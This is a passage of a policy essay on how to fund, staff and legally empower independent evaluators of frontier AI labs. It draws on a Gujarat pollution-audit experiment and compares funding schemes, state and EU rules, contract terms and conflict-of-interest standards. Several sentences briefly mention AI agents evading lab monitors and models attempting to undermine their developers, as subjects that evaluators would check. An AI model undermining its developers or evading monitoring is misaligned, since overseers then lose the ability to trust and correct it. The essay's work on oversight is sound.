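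With the regulator's help, the researchers tried a different system on 233 of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
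- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. At those plants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Under the new system the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when a plant hadn't hired them. This suggests that the false reports came more from the old system's incentives than from the auditors'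 character.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the most extreme readings.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalized plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

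Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected each one to depend on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with backchecks. Without backchecks, a better-paid auditor could keep the extra money. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would have good reason to skip them.

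Auditors in the new system reported sharply more pollution as soon as the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that it had an effect. But the researchers introduced it for all of those auditors at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the increase.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the results might fade after two years if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator was persuaded and, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment.

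### What would differ for AI

Backchecks work for pollution because two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same pipe. A second team could also repeat a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, if the lab gave the team the same checkpoint. But METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models would be much harder to backcheck, because METR itself found the evidence ambiguous. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with a second team could even do harm, by encouraging them to guess what that team would say.

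There are also far fewer AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organizations can assess a frontier lab from the inside. If most of them share the same funders and assumptions, choosing among them at random won't achieve much. Evaluators also need months to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do with a client's books. Longer assignments would give evaluators more time to form friendships with lab staff, but the lab couldn't end them early.

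Gujarat's regulator also had legal powers that nobody has over most AI labs. It could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Even so, around 30 percent of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, sometimes because they had closed or didn't qualify. A lab that faces no penalty could refuse an evaluator it didn't like, or accept the evaluator and ignore the report, as the moderately dirty plants seem to have done.

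The experiment also didn't test whether companies would accept paying for scrutiny they couldn't control, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

### Who pays, who picks and who can stop the money

Other fields have found several ways to separate the company from the money, and a few AI groups have adopted rules of their own.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator or the work | Who can stop the money |
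|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the lab | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Donations, with lab money refused | Donors | The evaluator and its donors | Each donor, for its own share |
| Cap on any one donor | Several donors | The evaluator and its donors | No single donor can stop most of it |
| Endowment | Donors, once | The endowment's trustees | Nobody, after the gift |
| Company-funded trust | The company, every few years | The trust or the body it pays for | The company, once the trust runs low |
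| Joint public and industry funding | A government and companies | Committees separate from the funders | Either side, for its own share |
| Compulsory levy | Every company the law covers | Whoever the law names | Lawmakers, or the regulator that approves the levy |

None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access to a lab. An evaluator with a secure income could still lose access to Claude at any time, but it could afford to publish its findings and spend a year on other work. An evaluator that relied on Anthropic's fees might not survive the loss.

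### Refusing lab money

The simplest rule is to refuse the labs' money. AI Now, a policy research institute that studies the technology industry's power, has accepted no money from corporate donors since mid-2022. The rule probably reduces its income, but AI Now can still gather the evidence it needs because its work doesn't depend on testing unreleased models.

METR needs the labs' cooperation, so it has to rely more on its funding rules to stay independent. It has never accepted payment from a lab for an evaluation, but it used to have looser rules about donations from lab employees. METR's *FYI*, a fundraising post apparently from 2025, said that it was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding.

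That limit would have let lab employees supply 49 percent of METR's budget, far above the 10 or 15 percent benchmark for audit clients. METR's *Why donate?* now says it can't accept any donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because many of Anthropic's staff will give through donor-advised funds. Without those words, an employee could recommend a grant to METR and the fund would count as the donor.

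METR could probably adopt the stricter rule because it had found other donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million for its work, from donors who had put roughly $38 million into a joint project with RAND. The $71 million in commitments that METR raised in 2026 made it still easier to refuse lab employees' money. But a small nonprofit that refused donations from everyone at Anthropic would lose some of the donors most interested in its work.

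Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger and better-established industries. This is a reasonable objection to METR's approach, because when METR evaluates a model without charging, its donors pay for a service that helps a very rich company. But the objection is mainly about who should bear the cost, and it doesn't require the lab to choose the evaluator or pay it directly.

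### What METR's rule leaves open

METR still accepts free tokens from labs, though it could pay for at least some of them. The roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI donated for the Hugging Face investigation equals about 0.6 percent of METR's recent commitments, though METR's total token use is probably much larger. Paying would make the tokens an ordinary purchase instead of a gift, but METR would still need a lab's permission to use models that the lab doesn't sell.

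The rule also covers employees but not investors, and it does not mention former employees, who may own just as many shares. METR lists among its supporters grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. It also lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers choose METR, the employee hasn't directed the gift, so METR's wording would seem to allow it.

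METR's partners may have different funding rules. Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). To find out who paid for that investigation, a reader has to look at both organizations.

Bak-Coleman thinks such ties undermine the independence of the whole field. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that had called on labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the organizations that checked BP and Shell.

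Most people would rightly be suspicious. The comparison is a good test of how the arrangement looks, but it leaves out what the donors have said. If Shell's early investors had publicly urged it to stop drilling, their charity would look different. Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection and says he is concerned with the structure, not individuals' intentions. That is fair, but no one can tell from the structure whether a particular report is wrong.

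A stricter rule would also be hard to write. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so an ordinary foundation may own a few through an index fund, and a ban on money from every shareholder could exclude most large donors. It would be more practical for METR to refuse donors who keep more than perhaps 5 percent of their wealth in one lab. METR would have to ask its donors what they own and publish enough of the answers for others to check.

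### Caps and endowments

An organization can cap the share of its money that comes from any one donor. FAR.AI has such a cap, a 10 percent limit on revenue from for-profit AI developers, but it doesn't apply to foundations.

Caps can be very expensive for groups that have one large supporter. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Apart from Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million, Epoch's itemized donations come to only about $2 million. If Epoch had allowed no donor to provide more than 25 percent of the total, the most it could have accepted from Coefficient Giving would have been:

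25% ÷ 75% × $2 million ≈ $0.7 million

Under a cap, Epoch would have had to turn down about $47 million unless it found other donors, and would have been tiny. A cap makes more sense as a target that a group approaches over several years. In the meantime, savings can provide some of the same protection, because a group with two years' spending in the bank has time to replace a donor who leaves.

An endowment protects an organization from funders who might threaten to withhold next year's grant. Donors give a large sum once, trustees invest it, and the organization spends part of the returns. If trustees spend 5 percent a year, an evaluator with a $20 million budget needs a $400 million endowment. At that rate, METR's $71 million would produce about $3.6 million a year, enough for seven researchers at the roughly $500,000 that it has offered for some jobs.

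The founders of the labs are among the people most able to give $400 million for AI evaluation. An irrevocable gift from one of them could still create an independent evaluator if the founder had no say in choosing the trustees and the trustees sold any lab shares they received. The larger risk is that an endowed evaluator could do poor work for decades, because nobody could cut off its funding, even for good reason. Its donors could reduce this risk by requiring outside reviews of its work and giving the trustees the power to replace its managers.

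### Trusts, joint funds and levies

Meta funded its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals over what Meta removes from its platforms, through something like a temporary endowment. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million into a trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back the money. The trust also holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end one without the trustees' consent, so Meta can't dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision.

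Meta can decline to add more money, though. A trust like this protects board members best just after the company has paid, and less each year as the money runs down. In the sixth year, a board that is about to rule against Meta knows that it will soon need another payment. Meta announced additional funding in May 2026, so it hasn't closed the board by withholding money. An AI lab could reduce the problem by adding to its trust every year, so that the trust always held enough for the next five years.

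The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution harms people, gets its money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors. This arrangement suits subjects on which government and industry distrust each other, because each has reason to watch for bias toward the other. It works less well if they want the same thing. A government that wants its country's labs to win a race might be as reluctant as the labs to fund research that could reflect badly on them.

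Some AI evaluators already receive public money. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is among METR's funders. But a government can cut such grants for political reasons, and it may also be a customer of the labs.

A compulsory levy is harder for a company to escape. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the auditors of American public companies, gets its money from fees that the law requires those companies and securities brokers to pay. A company that doesn't pay faces legal action. The SEC oversees the board's budget. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

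However, the PCAOB's levy pays only for the board itself. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Before Congress created the board in 2002, three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, which could have made auditors less dependent on their clients, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. A similar board for AI would catch some careless evaluators, but labs could still pick the evaluators they liked.

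Suppose three labs with yearly revenues of $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion each pay 0.2 percent into a common fund. They contribute $100 million, $80 million and $20 million, for a total of $200 million. If payment is voluntary, the largest lab can halve the fund by leaving. If the law requires payment, the lab can't leave, but it can still lobby for a lower rate, and a cut to 0.1 percent would also halve the fund.

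### The fund administrator

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a levy that would pay for the evaluations themselves. It would go to a fund administrator, a body that hires evaluators on the public's behalf. The system would work as follows:

1. Lawmakers require AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work a company's models are likely to need, and a publicly accountable body approves it.
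2. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify, and for what kinds of work. It does no evaluations itself.
3. The fund administrator collects the fees. It belongs to the oversight body but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators take part.
4. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. They cover ordinary evaluations; a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents; shared methods, training and new evaluators; public reporting; and the running of the system.
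5. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks their expertise, staffing and security first, and compares prices only among the bids that pass.
6. The company can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification. It can't pick a replacement.
7. The administrator pays in stages, when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect, and submits its final assessment. It doesn't see the findings, and the fee doesn't depend on them.

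Several of these steps resemble the Gujarat system. The lab would no longer choose its evaluator, a central pool would pay, and the oversight body would recheck some completed work, including a random sample. Neither the lab nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test.

The proposal relies mainly on a committee to choose evaluators, rather than on chance as Gujarat's system did. This is sensible when evaluators vary a lot in skill, since a random draw could send a team of biologists to examine a lab's computer security. But it gives the committee a lot of power, and in a small field its members may know most of the bidders. When several bidders are good enough, the proposal allows either rotation or a further competition. Drawing lots among them would leave the committee less discretion and be closer to what worked in India.

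Kalkar and colleagues also oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because that would reward exaggeration. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy, but AI evaluation mostly lacks the repeatable measurements that such a bonus needs.

Payment in stages would be hard on small evaluators. Suppose one wins a nine-month, $3 million job and spends the money evenly. If the first payment comes after four months, the evaluator will already have spent about $1.3 million. METR could cover that, but a new firm with five employees probably couldn't, so the fund would end up hiring the same few organizations. Paying part of the fee at the start would solve most of the problem.

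The system also depends on politics, because lawmakers would have to create it and whoever approved the fees could later cut its funding. Most of the bodies it requires don't exist yet, and setting them up could take years.

Labs could start a voluntary version much sooner by paying into a fund that an independent administrator controlled. Clothing brands do something similar under the International Accord, paying for a shared workplace safety program on a sliding scale. Brands choose whether to sign, so the program relies on their goodwill, as a voluntary AI fund would. But if each lab irrevocably deposited several years' fees up front, a lab that left after a bad report would already have paid for the next few reports.

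## Rules on access, publication and staff conflicts

A lab that has paid five years of evaluation fees in advance can still deny the evaluator access or offer the evaluator's best researcher a job. Preventing this takes rules about access and staff as well as money. A law can bind labs that object to it, whereas a contract binds only labs that sign it, and usually not for long. Voluntary standards mostly bind the evaluators that adopt them.

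### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

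Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for developers that searched for qualified evaluators but found none. The developer chooses the evaluators and should give them appropriate access, but the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and describes the workshop in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

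Illinois's SB 315 is a statute, so large labs can't opt out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that from 2028 these labs must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section of the law on safety frameworks. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues say the law names no authority to approve them. A lab can therefore hire any auditor that meets those two conditions. Someone will also have to decide how an auditor retained by a lab can be financially independent of it.

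The Illinois audit covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. The law requires a lab to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a lab with a weak framework might pass the audit by following it faithfully. The auditor needs records relevant to the lab's legal duties, but not necessarily access as broad as METR has at Anthropic.

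California took a different approach in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Candidates must obtain the designation by 2028. Developers do not have to use these organizations, so one could be designated and still have no access to any lab. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

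Connecticut will select up to five verification organizations for a voluntary pilot. Companies whose systems they verify can get "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. This encourages companies to give evaluators access, but also to look for an evaluator that is likely to pass them.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce would check every six months whether the largest developers were controlling catastrophic risks. As of October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced, not enacted. A separate discussion draft from June would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except those over willful misconduct. It would also override some state AI laws, so its final wording could greatly affect Illinois.

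| Rule | Status | Must labs accept an evaluator? | Who decides on the evaluator? | Is access guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code that helps show compliance with a law | Signatories must, with exceptions | The lab | "Appropriate" access, loosely defined |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | The lab, within limits | Probably enough to check compliance |
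| California SB 813 | Law, with designations by 2028 | No | The state designates, and a willing lab picks | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department would license evaluators | Depends on the final text |

None of these measures would have a public body assign evaluators to labs, as the researchers assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat. The Illinois law and the federal bill would still reduce a lab's leverage, because a lab that dismissed an evaluator after a dispute would have to admit another. They would not help the evaluator that was dismissed.

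Legal authority doesn't guarantee good evidence either. When Michigan's auditor general requested data on an algorithm that the state's unemployment agency used, the agency had to rely on the outside company that supplied the system. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor general didn't get credible, complete and timely data, which held back later audits.

A law also has to specify what happens after a bad report. Anthropic floated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A finding that a lab's monitors miss half of its agents' misbehavior might be very serious but still not meet that threshold.

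### Terms an evaluator could ask for

Until the Illinois audits begin, American evaluators' access to labs' internal systems depends almost entirely on contracts. Several groups proposed terms for these contracts in September 2026, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI and elsewhere, has the most detailed terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), gained more than 100 signatures within the month, including those of the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI.

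Apollo Research published its proposals at the end of September and signed a contract with OpenAI in November, so its column below shows both what it proposed and what it accepted.

| Term | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Equal to that of senior staff who do similar assessments, with candid one-on-one conversations | Asked for an employee's access; accepted limited access |
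| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | A time-limited process to protect a short list of critical interests | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because it is unfavorable |
| Editorial control | Evaluator | Evaluator | Apollo publishes two reports of its own |
| Notice of redactions | Evaluator says whether they are material to its conclusions | Evaluator is open about its access and terms | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
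| Serious disagreements | Go to the board or another oversight body, then to a government | Evaluator can speak directly to the board | Apollo can say publicly what it couldn't assess |

The proposals mostly agree, but a lab could interpret several of the terms in its own favor. For example, the forum's letter would allow redactions to protect "critical interests in intellectual property". That exception wouldn't be very narrow if the lab alone decided what it covered, and Anthropic could have cited it to justify its redactions to METR's November report.

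Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that would make final, legally binding decisions on access disputes. Before testing began, the evaluator would write a plan listing the evidence it needed. If the company objected to a request, it would have to suggest an alternative, and the authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, since it lets online platforms propose other ways to meet researchers' requests for data.

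They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable result, which would make it less useful for a lab to hide information. At present, an evaluator that can't see a lab's monitoring records may report on something else instead. Under this rule, it would publish a formal finding that the lab hadn't shown that its monitoring worked.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the lab give the evaluator a reason for any refusal. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. A senior employee would be accountable for the lab's response, and the lab would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The worst would go to a government only if everything else had failed, which could be late if a model was already dangerous.

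The forum's letter is stronger on retaliation, calling for protection against vengeful lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The safe harbor proposal would give similar protections to researchers who use public interfaces. The letter would also bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with frontier labs. Accenture would fail this condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic.

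Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an approach in which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify specific claims a developer makes about its own safety. In the OpenAI pilot, one claim is that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers, and another is that models haven't attempted this during internal use. A precise claim is harder for a lab to evade than a general assurance. But if the lab writes the claims, it also sets much of the agenda, and an evaluator could spend four months confirming them while the real problem was one they didn't cover.

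SecureBio has adopted some practices that don't need a lab's permission. It publishes its own report alongside the lab's when that is safe, so that readers don't have to rely on the lab's summary. It says whether redactions materially affected its conclusions, and it doesn't let developers remove results because they are unfavorable. It can only request other things, such as a copy of the model without its safety filters. If the lab refuses, SecureBio can report that its access was inadequate.

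Events since the forum's letter have already shown how hard it is to hold out for better terms. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and its chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot at OpenAI with access it openly described as less than employee-like. That may have been a sensible way to start, but it also suggests that OpenAI could find a good evaluator without meeting the forum's minimum conditions.

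### AEF-1

The forum also published a formal standard for evaluators, AEF-1, in December 2025. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used it, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office endorsed its key provisions. The standard is still voluntary, but evaluators that follow it must disclose relevant conflicts of interest and can't be under the organizational or financial control of the company they are evaluating.

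The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. Joe Bak-Coleman describes large gaps in the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). One checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" works for the lab or a direct competitor. Someone who left the lab last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman points out that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November was in talks with the company about a job, and that METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently didn't hide the talks. But disclosure didn't remove the conflict, because a reader who learns that an unnamed evaluator may soon work for Anthropic can't tell which judgments to discount.

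A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, less than a year after leaving that company. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his OpenAI job.

Most scientific journals avoid this problem by asking about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. AEF-1 could adopt the same period by changing one line of its checklist.

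Bak-Coleman's other main complaint is about competitors. AEF-1 forbids the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid a rival from doing so. Evaluators would only have to disclose a rival's stake. If Goodfire assessed OpenAI while Anthropic still owned part of Goodfire, for example, it would have to disclose Anthropic's shares. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

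He also argues that the standard can't deal with a lab's power over future access. He is right, but no conflict policy could deal with it, because only the lab or a lawmaker can promise an evaluator that it will be allowed back.

### A conflicted evaluator

Maya, a hypothetical engineer, left a lab 18 months ago to join an evaluator. She still owns $400,000 of the lab's shares, and she lives with her partner, who helps run the lab's system for monitoring AI agents. Her new employer wants her to lead an assessment of that system, and she is probably the best-qualified person to do it.

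| Rules | Her shares | Her partner's job | Her old job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclose | Disclose, under the general duty | The employment question misses it |
| METR's test of outsiders' trust | Would probably fail | Would almost certainly fail | Depends on what she worked on |
| Apollo Research | Bars her from this evaluation | Bars her if shared income counts as a financial interest | No published rule |
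| US financial audit rules | Sell before joining the audit | Bars her if the partner has a key role in the accounts | Bars her from auditing the period when she worked there |

The last row has to be adapted for AI labs. The SEC's rules do not consider an auditor independent if someone on the audit team, or that person's spouse, partner or dependent, owns shares in the client. The same applies if a team member's close relative does the client's accounting or oversees its financial reports. At an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to those jobs would be building or running the system under assessment, as Maya's partner does. A partner's unrelated job at the lab, such as working in the cafeteria, would probably not be a conflict.

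Auditors also face a cooling-off rule. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reports, the firm must usually wait at least a year before auditing that client again. The lead audit partner has to leave the account after five years and stay off it for another five. An AI evaluator with only three people who understand a lab would struggle to rotate its lead evaluator this way.

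Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships and want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also mentions cooling-off periods, but as a way to protect a lab's secrets. Protecting secrets only requires keeping an evaluator from joining a rival lab, while independence requires keeping her from joining the lab she has just assessed.

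Coefficient Giving, a funder, faces the same issue when its staff have ties to grantees. When it funded OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed Karnofsky's engagement, so readers could at least judge the relationship. Disclosure is less useful when an evaluation relies on secret evidence, because readers can't check whether the conflict affected the findings.

Maya can sell her shares, but her partner's job is a harder problem. Even if she is fair, a harsh report could hurt her partner's career and strain their relationship. Her employer should give the assessment to someone else. It could still ask her where the lab keeps its records and what to look for, much as the cardiologists let a conflicted panelist speak but not vote. She could lead an assessment of a different lab, but if the two labs compete closely, she should sell her shares first.

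### How long to make people wait

A cooling-off period weakens the incentive to please a future employer, but it doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of an evaluator who could more than double her pay at a lab, a harsh report cost her an expected $55,000 for each year she might have worked there. Over the next four years, that comes to $220,000. If she had to wait a year before joining, she would have three years at stake:

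3 × $55,000 = $165,000

A one-year wait therefore leaves three-quarters of the incentive in place. A three-year wait would leave only a quarter, but would make the evaluator's job much less attractive. She had a 20 percent chance of a job that paid $550,000 more, so each year of waiting costs her an expected $110,000 whether or not she writes a harsh report. Some good researchers would decide not to become evaluators. Paying people during the wait would help, if donors or a common fund could afford it.

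### The shortage of experts

The most practical objection to strict rules is that few people can do this work. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators and a heavy overlap between labs' staff and the evaluators the labs hire. The overlap, however, is a reason for strict rules. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that warns of an ideological "monoculture", because the two groups share friends and ways of thinking about risk.

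The wording of a conflict-of-interest rule affects how many assessors remain eligible. Suppose 100 people can assess a frontier lab from the inside, and 60 of them used to work at one of three labs, 20 at each. Banning all former lab employees would leave 40 people. Barring them only from assessing their own former lab would leave 80 for each lab. If half of each lab's former employees left more than two years ago, limiting that bar to two years after departure would leave 90.

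The narrower bans seem well worth their drawbacks, but a total ban does not. Evaluators could also recruit more widely. Kalkar and colleagues suggest independent tests of evaluators' skills, like those forensic laboratories use, which would let capable outsiders show their ability without a reference from someone at a frontier lab.

### Compliant but weak auditors

A different worry about legal mandates is that if thousands of pages of rules create a guaranteed market, firms may learn to satisfy the rules with little effort and without finding much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Under Connecticut's offer of help in court, for example, a company's certificate might count against a person harmed by its AI system, even if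 the evaluator had looked at something unrelated to the harm.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, has asked who audits the AI auditors under the White House accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair. Illinois, for instance, will require audits before anyone has agreed on what makes an AI auditor competent.

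Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose standard terms of engagement, so that labs can't shop around for the least demanding auditor. They would also label each audit with one of four assurance levels. At the first, which roughly matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the company as a whole. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

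Although these labels wouldn't make a weak audit stronger, they would make it harder for a lab to present passing a first-level audit as proof that its models were safe. A legislature could also require a higher level once enough evaluators could provide it.
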